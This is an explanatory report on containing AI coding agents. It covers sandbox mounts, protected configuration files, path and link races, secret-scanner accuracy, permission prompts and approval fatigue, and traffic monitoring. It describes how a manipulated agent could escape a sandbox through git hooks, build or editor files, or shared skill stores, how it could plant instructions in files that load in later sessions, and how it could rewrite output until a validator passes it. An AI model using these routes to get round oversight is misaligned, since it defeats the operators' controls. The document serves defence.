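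An agent that has fixed a bug can ask for a pull request through a tool, but the tool only records the request. GitHub's software checks the request after the agent has exited. Whoever sets up the workflow decides which kinds of request to permit and how many. By default, the limit is one pull request per run, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. A second AI agent, with no permission to change anything, also looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow ends without making any changes, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*.

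If the checks pass, a new job downloads the current version of the project, applies the agent's edits to a new branch and opens a pull request, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job applies the edits to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. The pull request opens as a draft by default, and the agent can't override that setting. Opening it doesn't start the project's automated tests unless the operator arranges this, which is inconvenient but keeps the agent's code from running automatically before anyone has looked at it.

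However, the design doesn't guarantee human review. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish text or merge pull requests automatically, so an operator who wants a person to approve these actions has to set that up. Some effects are hard to reverse. A comment can be read, copied and emailed to subscribers as soon as the job posts it, and if one request in a linked series fails, GitHub doesn't undo the earlier ones. A "staged" mode lets operators preview what the requests would do without carrying them out.

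### What Cowork's mount modes protect

Many tasks do need a shared folder, and the operator can then limit what the agent may do in it. Anthropic offers three kinds of mount in Claude Cowork:

| Mode | What it permits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading files | The agent can leak what it reads |
| Read-write | Reading, changing and deleting files | The agent can damage or delete anything in the folder |
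| Read-write-no-delete | Reading and changing files, but not deleting them | The agent can spoil a file's contents |

The no-delete mode suits work such as adding reports to an archive, where the agent has no reason to delete anything. But an agent that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it, and Anthropic's description doesn't mention any protection against overwriting, so users still need backups. Company administrators can also restrict which folders their staff may mount.

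None of these modes distinguishes between a document and a file that some other program will treat as instructions.

### How a text file becomes a command

Programming tools routinely read settings from a project folder and act on them without asking, so an agent can affect the host without leaving its sandbox or writing anywhere it lacks permission. For example, an agent might add a few lines to a code editor's task file. Nothing happens inside the sandbox, but when the user later opens the project outside it, the editor reads the file and starts the task, which can do anything the user can.

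Docker lists the files that behave this way, and several of them look harmless:

| What the agent changes | What makes it run |
|---|---|
| Git hooks, which are scripts in the hidden `.git` folder | Committing or pushing code |
| Build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json` | Building the project or installing its dependencies |
| Editor settings | Opening the project |
| Settings for automated tests and releases | Pushing code to the server, where they run |
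| A coding agent's settings | Starting the agent |

Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` contain ordinary prose, but coding agents load them automatically. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can change one gains lasting influence over the agent's behaviour. If the next session runs with fewer restrictions, the planted text influences an agent with more access.

Docker recommends treating files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before use. The usual review relies on Git's list of changes, which doesn't cover the `.git` folder, so the user has to check the hooks separately. Opening the folder to inspect it may also run the code the review is meant to catch. Zed points out that a language server, a program that analyses code while the user edits it, may run parts of a Rust project. Some command-line prompts run Git every time they appear. It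 is safer to read the changes in a viewer that never runs project code.

Clone mode solves only part of this problem. Commits don't include the `.git` folder, so an agent can't use them to plant a hook in the user's repository. But they do include build files and editor settings, which become dangerous once the user merges them and opens or builds the project.

Besides writing files that reach the host, programs in a local Docker sandbox can put text on the host's clipboard. A user who then pastes into a terminal may run a command without having read it. Docker advises users to check the clipboard after running untrusted code.

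*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported boundary failures in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Nearly all of them happened because a trusted program outside the sandbox later used something the agent had written.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Many coding tools ask users whether they trust a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. In three of these vulnerabilities, code ran before this question appeared.

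In the most direct case, a developer downloads someone else's repository to review a pull request. The repository includes a Claude Code settings file that defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain event. Claude Code read project settings while starting up, so it ran the attacker's command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had accepted it.

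Claude Code's developers had assumed that a file already on the user's computer was safe to load. Anthropic fixed this by waiting until the user accepts the prompt before reading or running any project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and receiving connections from the same machine like a request from the internet.

Here the attacker wrote the repository, and no agent had to misbehave. But an agent with write access to the settings file can do the same thing, and the repair offers less protection against that because the user has usually accepted the folder before the agent changes the file. The settings therefore also need protection while the agent is running.

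### Files the agent should never change

NVIDIA forbids agents to modify any application's configuration files, including those in the agent's working folder, and says the software shouldn't let the user approve exceptions. Only the user may change these files, by hand. NVIDIA's reason is that hooks and the start-up commands for tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape its limits. A malicious hook in a shared repository can also affect everyone who downloads the repository.

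Removing the option to approve is sensible, since a request to adjust a settings file looks routine and many users would accept it. However, the rule also means that a user can no longer ask the agent to fix its own configuration. NVIDIA bases the rule on its security team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks it prevents.

Products follow the rule to different degrees. A direct mount in Docker lets the agent write to every file in the table above. Zed's sandbox blocks writes to a project's Git metadata, including the hooks, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. But Zed acknowledges that an agent can create a second repository inside the project and control that repository's metadata, which Git may later act on outside the sandbox. The block also applies only to the agent's terminal commands, and separate permissions govern its built-in editing tools.

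By default, GitHub's workflows refuse any code change that touches a protected file. Protected files include dependency lists, agent instructions and anything in a top-level folder whose name begins with a dot, where tools tend to keep their settings. `README.md` is also protected, because agents often load it as background. An operator can switch the protection off, or have GitHub open an issue instead so that a person can apply the change by hand. If a reusable workflow receives a policy value it doesn't recognise, it fails closed by blocking the change.

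No such list is complete. Docker warns that `Makefile` and Rust's `Cargo.toml`, among other files, can run code during a build, but neither is on GitHub's published list. NVIDIA's rule has a similar limit, because a coding agent often has to edit build files. For narrow tasks, an operator can instead list the only files the agent may change. An agent that writes release notes then can't alter a build file, even if no one thought to protect it.

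### When a path leads somewhere else

All these rules depend on identifying files correctly, which software usually does by path, the written location of a file. *Takedown* (2025), a study of eight coding agents, found 15 security issues and attributed them mainly to programming mistakes and inadequate policies, such as allowing file operations outside the working folder.

A symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location, can make a sound policy fail. If `/project/notes` links to the folder that holds the user's SSH keys, a program that checks only the text of the path allows access because the path begins with `/project`. The operating system then follows the link to the keys. Anthropic therefore warns that software must resolve links before validating the path. In this example, the resolved path lies outside the project, so the program would deny access.

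A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it has no target path to resolve and check. If a file in a directly mounted folder has another name elsewhere on the host, a sandboxed agent can read and change it through its name in that folder. Docker says its file access policies don't prevent this, because they evaluate only the path inside the folder. An agent generally can't create a hard link to a file it has no access to, so the likelier danger is links that already exist. Some package managers create them to save disk space, so an agent that edits a package file in one project could also change it in every other project linked to the same file. Clone mode prevents this because the sandbox can't write to the original repository.

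An agent can get around a correct path check if it can change the file afterwards. A program might check `/project/report.txt`, find an ordinary file and approve it. Before the program opens the file, the agent replaces it with a link to a private file, which the program then opens instead. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Sandlock guards against the same problem with network addresses by copying the address before checking it.

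Zed handles this on Linux by opening the file or folder and keeping it open. This gives Zed a handle on the object itself, so renaming it or putting a link in its place no longer changes what Zed has approved. The method is less reliable on Windows, where Zed's sandbox runs in a Linux layer. If the project is on the Windows drive, Linux can keep its own reference fixed but can't guarantee that the underlying Windows file stays the same. Zed's developers haven't managed to exploit this, but they warn users about it because they found no documentation that rules it out.

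### Check a copy, and use the same copy

The race disappears if the agent can't change a file after the host has checked it. A program outside the sandbox copies each finished file to a folder that the agent can't write to. The validator checks the copy, and the host uses only that copy. Altering the original during copying doesn't get around the check, because the validator checks the finished copy.

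Agent Embassy's validator reads files in the outbox, where the agent can still change them after they pass. Moving approved files to another folder helps but isn't quite enough by itself. A move within the same disk normally changes only the file's name, so a program in the sandbox that already has the file open can keep writing to it. Copying avoids this particular problem because it creates a new file that the agent has never had open.

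The copying program has access to the host, so if it follows a link that the agent left in the outbox, it may copy one of the operator's private files into the approved output. It should refuse links and accept only ordinary files up to a fixed size.

GitHub's workflows come close to this design. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, requires the agent's job to send requests to the privileged job through GitHub's artifact storage, where jobs upload files for later jobs to download. It forbids using a shared file system for this, on the grounds that artifact storage provides access control, a record of activity and evidence of tampering. The agent has stopped by the time the privileged job downloads the requests.

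Docker's clone mode provides similar protection through Git, which names each commit by a hash of its contents. If the agent changes a commit after the user has fetched it, the result is a new commit with a different name. The protection holds as long as the user merges the commit they reviewed, not a newer one fetched since.

A fixed copy ensures that the host uses exactly what the validator read. Whether the contents are safe still depends on how good the validator's checks are.

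### Stores that sandboxes share

Writes can also pass from one sandbox to another. Docker Sandboxes can share a folder of agent skills stored on the host, so a skill the user installs once is also available in later sandboxes.

Docker warns that a sandbox with write access to this store can change skills that other sandboxes load, including sandboxes with read-only access. If an agent working on an untrusted project changes a skill, an agent with access to a confidential project may later run the changed version. The change doesn't run on the host by itself, but one untrustworthy sandbox with write access puts every sandbox that uses the store at risk.

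Docker seems to have changed the default access that sandboxes have to its shared store of agent skills. In one edition of Docker's *Share agent skills*, sandboxes mount the store with write access unless the user opts out. Newer Docker documentation gives read-only as the default, although a diagram on the same page still describes write access. Upgrading doesn't alter existing sandboxes, so those created under the old default can still write to the store until the user deletes and recreates them. Users can opt a sandbox out of the store for untrusted work.

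SideKernel has a similar weak point. A `save` command inside the sandbox stores installed packages and settings in an image that later sandboxes start from. Prasakis mentions no approval step for this command and lists no risk for it, although other SideKernel features, such as restoring network access, require the user's consent. A compromised agent might therefore be able to use it to put a tampered tool in every future sandbox.

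GitHub workflows can store data in a cache for later runs. The GitHub draft defines cache poisoning as a less trusted run writing data that a more trusted run then uses without checking its origin. The draft tries to keep such runs apart by sorting them into four levels of trust and giving each level a separate branch of the cache, where only runs at that level can write. Docker's skills store has no comparable division, so its users have to decide for themselves which sandboxes belong together.

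An agent's writes can also affect its own later sessions. Anthropic notes that instructions planted in an agent's memory, its `CLAUDE.md` file or its mounted folder load again each time the agent starts. Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove them if the folder is on the host. After a suspected attack, the operator therefore has to inspect or restore everything that outlasted the session, including any shared skills, before restarting the agent.

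## What can a validator catch, and what does it miss?

Agent Embassy's validator looks for private keys, text that resembles an API key, oversized files and symbolic links. Ashita Orbis keeps the patterns in a settings file of about 40 lines. The API key patterns match the prefixes of providers' keys, such as `sk-` for OpenAI and `AKIA` for Amazon. Providers sometimes change their formats, so the operator has to keep the patterns up to date. Rejected files go to `outbox/rejected/`, each with its report.

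Agents can put secrets in their files even without an attacker. During its 37-day run, Ashita Orbis's agent built a skill to detect credentials in its own files, then wrote its own credentials into at least ten of them. One of those files was an operating manual with its Moltbook key. The essay mentions no pattern for Moltbook keys, so the validator might well have passed that manual.

### What the agent controls

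The agent has more influence on the validator's verdict than Ashita Orbis acknowledges. It can't contact the validator over a network or edit its rules, but it chooses the content, name, size and number of the files the validator reads, and when they arrive.

The rejection reports could also help an agent get a file past the validator. They are stored in the outbox, and the essay doesn't mention anything that stops the agent from reading them. An honest agent could use a report to remove a key it had included by mistake, but a manipulated one could keep rewriting the file until it passed. Moving the reports out of the agent's reach prevents this, though the operator then has to pass on any useful feedback.

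A malformed file might also crash the validator, leaving later files unscanned in the outbox, where they would look the same as files that had passed. GitHub's workflows handle this better. No other job can make changes until the job that inspects the agent's output finishes and returns a "safe" verdict, so a crash blocks the output.

GitHub's inspector is itself an AI agent, so the output it reads could contain instructions meant to manipulate it. A manipulated inspector could wrongly approve a file, but it couldn't edit the project because it has no permission to change anything. It uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so the same malicious instructions may work on both.

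### Three questions about a file

An operator may want a validator to decide whether a file is well formed, whether it contains a secret, or whether it is safe to act on. Fixed rules work much better for some of these questions than for others:

| Question | Example of a fixed rule | What the rule can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file well formed? | Accept only ordinary text files under one megabyte | Everything, if the operator can specify the format exactly |
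| Does it contain a secret? | Reject text that begins like an Amazon key | Only secrets with a known format or a known value |
| Is it safe to act on? | Reject changes to build files | Only the particular dangers that the rule lists |

A strict format can prevent problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. For example, a field that accepts only "yes" or "no" has no room for a password. But many tasks, including the comparison of two libraries described earlier, need free text.

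The risk from a secret in a file depends on where the file goes. In Agent Embassy, the operator reads the outbox and usually has access to the agent's secrets anyway, so the danger comes when the operator publishes the file or sends it to someone else. GitHub's workflows can post an agent's output on a public page, so the check has to happen before posting.

Safety depends even more on what happens after the check. A script that deletes a folder may do what the user asked or destroy files they needed, and its text is the same in both cases. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can work out, for every other program, how it will behave when it runs.

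### How accurate are secret scanners?

Researchers usually report a scanner's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and its recall, which is the share of real secrets it finds. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories. Its creators had labelled 97,479 suspicious strings by hand and found 15,084 real secrets, many of them repeats. Five of the scanners illustrate the range of results:

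| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

Recall here means the share of distinct secrets that a scanner found at least once in the repository. No scanner did well on both measures.

Basak and colleagues then examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each scanner. Many false alarms came from loose patterns, such as one that treated any name ending in "key" as a secret, including "testkey". Others came from relying on entropy, a measure of how random a text looks. TruffleHog gave "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a slightly higher entropy score than a jumble of letters and digits. The scanners missed secrets because they had faulty patterns, lacked rules for some kinds of key or skipped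 some file types.

The results probably overstate how well Gitleaks and TruffleHog perform. According to *AssetHarvester* (2024), the creators of SecretBench used both tools to assemble it, so secrets that neither tool can detect are more likely to be missing. AssetHarvester's method found 86 secrets that weren't in SecretBench. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a scanner for web traffic, acknowledges a similar problem. Its list of real secrets came mainly from a language model, so a secret that both the model and a human analyst overlooked wouldn't count as a miss. Its developers also wrote some of the scanner's rules knowing which kinds of credential their test environment contained.

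Scanner rankings also change with the data. *Argus* (2025) found 635 false alarms from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog in ten popular repositories. In the study by Basak and colleagues, TruffleHog had more than three times as many as Gitleaks. An operator would learn more from trying a scanner on their own agent's files than from either ranking.

Even a pattern for a well-known key format can miss a key because of the text around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in 12 contexts, such as a quoted setting, a list or a web address. When the key was in parentheses in a function call, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it normally detected, because its patterns for those six don't allow a closing parenthesis after the key.

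Mishra also tested a scanner of her own, which detected almost all other keys but only 52% of those ending in a hyphen. It missed every SendGrid key with that ending, or about one SendGrid key in 64. Her first fix looked correct, but it made two rules miss keys they had previously caught. Anyone who edits a validator's patterns should therefore rerun tests like these after each change.

### Secrets in ordinary sentences

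Like bug reports on GitHub, an agent's report mixes prose with commands and log extracts. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used 761 patterns to find 54,148 suspicious strings in these bug reports. They labelled the strings by hand, and only 5,881 (11%) were real secrets.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained language models to classify each string from a 200-character excerpt around it. The best model found 836 of the 888 secrets in the test set and wrongly flagged 46 of 7,235 harmless strings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.5%. When they tried their approach on 178 other repositories, the score fell to 81.6%.

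This method considers only strings that a pattern has already matched, so the test set can't show how many secrets the patterns missed. They could easily miss the password in Ashita Orbis's example of a report that begins "The user's database password is hunter2". A pattern describes the form of a text, and "hunter2" has no distinctive form. A rule for the phrase "password is" would catch this sentence but miss "log in with hunter2". It would also flag harmless instructions such as "the default password is on the label".

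A validator can catch leaks of passwords the operator already has by searching for their exact values. Ashita Orbis is too pessimistic about these passwords in saying that nobody can write a specific rule for such a leak because they don't know in advance what the information looks like. One drawback of searching for exact values is that the validator then holds a list of passwords, and it still misses any password that the agent has encoded or split between files. Confidential information such as a plan to close an office is harder to catch because the agent can express it in many ways. Recognising it takes a person or a language model that has been told what is confidential.

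### Classifiers that inspect an agent's work

Classifiers can consider context that pattern matching misses, but they can also mistake legitimate actions for attacks. *Parallax* (2026) put 50 legitimate agent actions through a series of checks, which blocked 18 at the strictest setting. Fourteen of those errors came from a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections, not on agents' actions. It labelled ordinary file writes, emails and web requests as attacks, with complete confidence.

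By default, the system sends those kinds of action to a language model instead, and with this setting it blocked none of the 50. This is encouraging, but 50 actions are too few to establish a low error rate. A system that wrongly blocks 2% of actions would have more than a one-in-three chance of blocking none of 50.

Sometimes the classifier lacks the information it needs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for the theft of data from an agent's memory. The detector raised false alarms in harmless sessions whenever the agent recalled a stored fact and then sent a message. It didn't consider the recipient, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team from one that emails it to a thief.

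A validator that reads only a finished file has the same difficulty, since its input doesn't include the task or the destination. GitHub gives its inspector the original instructions along with the output, which should help, but its documentation includes no accuracy figures.

False alarms matter less when software can deal with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system that finds and protects sensitive fields in the data an agent reads. In tests on 996 scenarios, wrongly marking up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive caused no leaks and left the system's usefulness score at about 82%. Failing to mark sensitive fields did cause leaks, which increased as more fields were missed. That system can therefore err on the side of caution, but a validator that refers files to a person takes some of that person's time with every false alarm.

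### Ten secrets in 10,000 files

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 files, of which 10 contain a secret. The validator catches 90% of the secrets and wrongly flags 2% of the other files:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a secret | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Contains no secret | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 209 | About 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged files, about 4%, contain a secret. The validator gives the right verdict on 98% of all files, less than the 99.9% it would get right by approving everything.

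The precision is low because harmless files outnumber files with secrets by 999 to 1. If half the files contained a secret, the same validator would have a precision of 98%. Tests on balanced data can therefore mislead operators. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 98.5% for a trained model, measured on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. The same model would have much lower precision where secrets are rare.

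Reducing false alarms saves the most work. If the validator wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless files instead of 2%, it would flag about 29 files, including the same nine that contain secrets. One way to reduce false alarms is to check whether a suspected key works. GitHub's example configuration runs TruffleHog in a mode that reports only verified keys, but this mode leaves out secrets TruffleHog can't verify, such as the password to a private database. Verification also needs a connection to the key's provider, which Agent Embassy's validator doesn't have.

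### What quarantine costs

If the validator in this example can only accept or reject, it throws out about 200 good files to stop nine bad ones. Quarantine, which Ashita Orbis proposed but didn't build, would hold all 209 for review. Orbis says Agent Embassy's structure makes quarantine straightforward to add, and the code may well be simple, but someone would still have to review the files.

Reviewing 209 files takes about an hour and three quarters at 30 seconds each, and over 17 hours at five minutes each, which is more realistic for a code change. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that reviewing the record of a cyberattack in July would take 147 hours at 30 seconds per action. Reviewing related actions in groups would take about 52 hours. Grouping could also help with quarantine, for example if 50 files contain the same dummy key.

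False alarms take time to review, and Basak and colleagues cite a warning that people stop using a tool if it raises too many of them. A reviewer who has just approved dozens of harmless files may also approve the next one without reading it properly.

Quarantine is therefore best kept for files that are hard to judge. The validator can automatically reject a complete private key and quarantine a string that might be a dummy key. An unreviewed file should stay in quarantine or expire, because releasing it automatically would bypass the review. The agent also must not be able to change quarantined files. Quarantine doesn't catch the tenth secret in the example, because the validator passed that file and nobody will review it.

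### Code that does harm later

A program can pass every check and still do harm when the user runs it. NVIDIA describes a similar problem with applications that check an agent's commands. The application can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't observe or control another program that the command launches. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to run a restricted one. Similarly, a build script might contain no harmful code itself but install a package that does. The user's computer downloads that package after the validator has approved the script.

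The sandbox can hide a script's harmful behavior. Suppose an agent writes a script that sends data to an outside server. Inside the sandbox, the proxy refuses the connection and the script carries on without it. When the user runs the script on the host, the connection succeeds, and the script can now read the user's own files. Similarly, a clean-up script with a mistaken path might delete only temporary files in the sandbox but years of documents on the host.

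Tests catch some of these problems, but they usually check that a program does what it should, not that it does nothing else. If the agent wrote the tests, they may also be based on the same misunderstandings as its code. Running the tests means running the agent's code, so the user should run them in a sandbox too.

A human reviewer can ask why a script needs a network connection or a new package, but few reviewers will read the whole package. GitHub lets operators add automatic tools such as Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, but like secret scanners, these tools can miss problems and raise false alarms.

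Running the code in a second sandbox lets the user see what it does before trusting it. This sandbox should start from a clean state, contain no real credentials, and record every attempted connection and changed file. In the earlier example, the record would show the script trying to contact the outside server. A clean result is some evidence that the code is safe, but not proof, because a program can behave differently on another machine or later. If the code doesn't need access to the host, it is safest to keep running it in a sandbox, where the restrictions still apply even if every check has missed something.

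## Who approves exceptions and watches the traffic?

When an agent needs a domain that isn't on its allowlist, the user, an administrator or a classifier decides whether it may connect. Who decides, and whether the permission lasts for one command or indefinitely, depends on the product.

Claude Code offers most of these arrangements. According to Anthropic, when a sandboxed command tries to reach an unlisted domain, it waits while Claude Code prompts the user. Choosing "Yes" allows the domain for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule for later sessions. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the domains a command needs, and the classifier evaluates the list together with the command. An administrator can also lock the allowlist so that the proxy refuses unlisted domains without prompting anyone.

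GitLab's flows run on a server, often with nobody watching, so a refused request stays refused until someone changes the configuration. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* sets the goal of showing users which attempts the sandbox blocked so they can adjust the list. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, also refuses requests first, and NVIDIA says the operator can then add a domain without restarting the sandbox.

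| Arrangement | Who decides | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, asking the user | The user | The session, or until someone deletes the saved rule |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A classifier | One command |
| Claude Code, locked list | An administrator, in advance | Until the administrator changes the list |
| GitLab flows | Administrators, and maintainers if permitted | Until someone changes the configuration |
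| OpenShell | The operator, after a refusal | Until the operator changes the policy |

A user asked to approve a connection has little information to judge it by. Without decryption, Claude Code's proxy can supply the destination's name but not what the command will send there. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* tells users to check that a command fits the task and that any network request is necessary. That is sound advice, but users often can't tell from a name whether a request is necessary, as with the second domain that Google's fonts need.

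Claude Code has a second, similar-looking request that grants far more access. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, with the user's full access to files and the network. A rule that approves every `curl` command also approves this retry without a prompt, so a user who only meant to allow downloads has also exempted them from the allowlist. Users and administrators can turn the retry off.

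### One approval, many later actions

NVIDIA advises against permissions that outlast the action they were meant for: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." In its example, a user lets the agent edit a shell startup file once for a good reason, the software saves the approval, and the agent later follows hidden instructions to plant a command in the file. Likewise, if a user allows access to a file-sharing site for one upload and the permission persists, a manipulated agent can upload something else an hour later.

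By this standard, only the auto mode arrangement in the table is narrow enough, and Claude Code's "don't ask again" is much too broad. It can also cover more than the user expects. Claude Code normally saves the rule for the current project, but if the company requires the sandbox and prevents projects from loosening it, Claude Code saves the rule in the user's own settings, where it applies to every project.

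Asking for approval every time produces more prompts, and NVIDIA itself warns that people get used to approving them. It therefore treats manual approval as a rarely used fallback. The agent works freely in its folder, an allowlist covers known needs, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations overrides any user's approval. Under this scheme, a domain that repeatedly needs approval belongs on the allowlist. This permission also lasts, but someone sets it as policy rather than granting it while waiting for a build to finish.

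### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Neither figure by itself shows that people approve prompts without reading them, though both are often taken as proof.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects those 10 and another 60 that are harmless but unhelpful. A careless user approves all 10 dangerous requests and rejects 70 harmless ones. Both approve 93% of requests. Company telemetry records the clicks, but judging their quality also requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

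In the August figures, users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People evidently do refuse when asked about the direction of the work, though they may reject plans more out of taste than caution.

Users' permission settings are more informative than their approval rates. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Those users had stopped making the decisions, so approval rates don't include their later actions.

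Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and testers caught six that it missed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

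This is the best evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's figures, and the gap is too large to dismiss, but the study may exaggerate the problem. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The result is also weak evidence about domain prompts, because Anthropic describes the planted requests only as dangerous commands.

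Anthropic's field data is harder to interpret. The company used a model to grade sessions from May and June that its safety system had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The sample also came only from accounts that share data with Anthropic.

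False alarms matter too, because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the March version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* is more sceptical of such systems, reporting that the company's security testers found that attackers routinely subvert language models set up to judge an agent's actions. It gives no rates for this and doesn't single out Anthropic's classifier, which reads less attacker-controlled text than most. The finding is a good reason to keep the fixed limits underneath the classifier.

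### Asking only about exceptions

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Commands run without approval inside the sandbox's boundary, and the user hears only about attempts to cross it.

The case for this arrangement is that people have limited attention and the user knows things no list contains. Someone who has asked for a comparison of two libraries can tell that a request to contact a payment service is odd. The decline in the study of testers suggests that people would answer more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, but Anthropic hasn't reported whether they judge the remaining 16 better.

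Experienced users seem to move away from approving individual steps. Anthropic says they approve automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. In the underlying data, as reported by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. The Decoder read Anthropic's study as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

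Neither reading shows whether experienced users supervise well. A new user can stop an action by clicking "no", but someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. Anthropic warns that this style of supervision depends on noticing when an agent is going wrong, which becomes harder as commands get more complicated and people run several agents at once.

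### Boundaries that no user can override

Asking the user to approve exceptions fails when the user doesn't know enough to decide or has been deceived. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee who pasted in what looked like a colleague's request might well have approved the network connection that request needed.

Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to evaluate shell commands. In Claude Code, a privileged program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, so hidden instructions or a tired user's click can get it to make an exception. The original version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant exceptions.

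If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't explain what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program onto the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on that code. It also moved local tool servers to the host and left administrators to decide which ones to permit. Those servers are therefore outside Cowork's absolute boundary, which still covers the code the agent runs.

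A company administrator can partly control network access in Claude Code by locking the domain list, requiring the sandbox and disabling retries outside it. But developers can still exempt commands from the sandbox in their own settings, and Anthropic provides no setting to prevent this. To enforce a firm limit, an administrator has to restrict the whole program, for example by running Claude Code in a container with its own firewall.

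Strict boundaries also lead people to find workarounds, as happened with the first Agent Embassy. Such boundaries work best where needs are predictable and someone can add a missing domain within hours. For developers trying unfamiliar tools, it seems more realistic to ask for approval when an agent requests an unlisted domain, and to keep a list of destinations that nobody may approve.

### What deserves an alert

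Once an exception is open, the traffic log is the main way to find out how the agent uses it. OpenShell's log records the program that tried to connect, along with the destination, port and reason for a refusal. Knowing the program is useful because an unfamiliar domain means something different when a package installer contacts it than when a script the agent just wrote does.

Operators who want more detailed logs from Claude Code can replace its built-in proxy with their own, but Claude Code's allowlist, deny rules and prompts no longer apply to traffic that goes through the replacement. An operator who only wants better logs could therefore remove the restrictions by accident. Forwarding the built-in proxy's traffic through a company proxy keeps the lists in force, although Claude Code then skips its check for hostnames that resolve to local addresses.

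InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) suggests several signals to watch for. Nearly all of them have harmless explanations as well:

| Departure from routine | Harmless explanation | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| A request to an unfamiliar domain | A package has moved its files | Hidden text may have named an attacker's server |
| Repeated failures, each followed by another approach | An installer is trying its mirrors | The agent may be looking for a way round the limits |
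| An attempt to read credentials | A tool needs to log in | The agent may be about to use access nobody gave it |
| Contact with a service unrelated to the task | A tool is sending usage statistics | A manipulated agent may be misusing the service |

Unusually large uploads belong on the list too. In the Cowork theft, the amount of data might have stood out even though the destination was routine.

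A single blocked request rarely justifies an urgent alert, because the proxy has already stopped the connection. A combination of events is more informative, such as a search for credentials followed by a request to a new domain. The proxy log contains only the request, so the operator also needs a record of commands and file access. Alerts are easier to set for a job that does the same thing every night than for a coding agent whose actions change with each task.

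### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections and reports suspicious activity to the security team. A command in Claude Code's local sandbox still runs as a process on the host, so EDR can normally monitor it.

When an agent runs in a virtual machine, EDR software on the host can detect the program that runs the machine but not the commands inside it. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork asked why their software couldn't inspect it. The isolation that contains the agent also blocks monitoring from the host.

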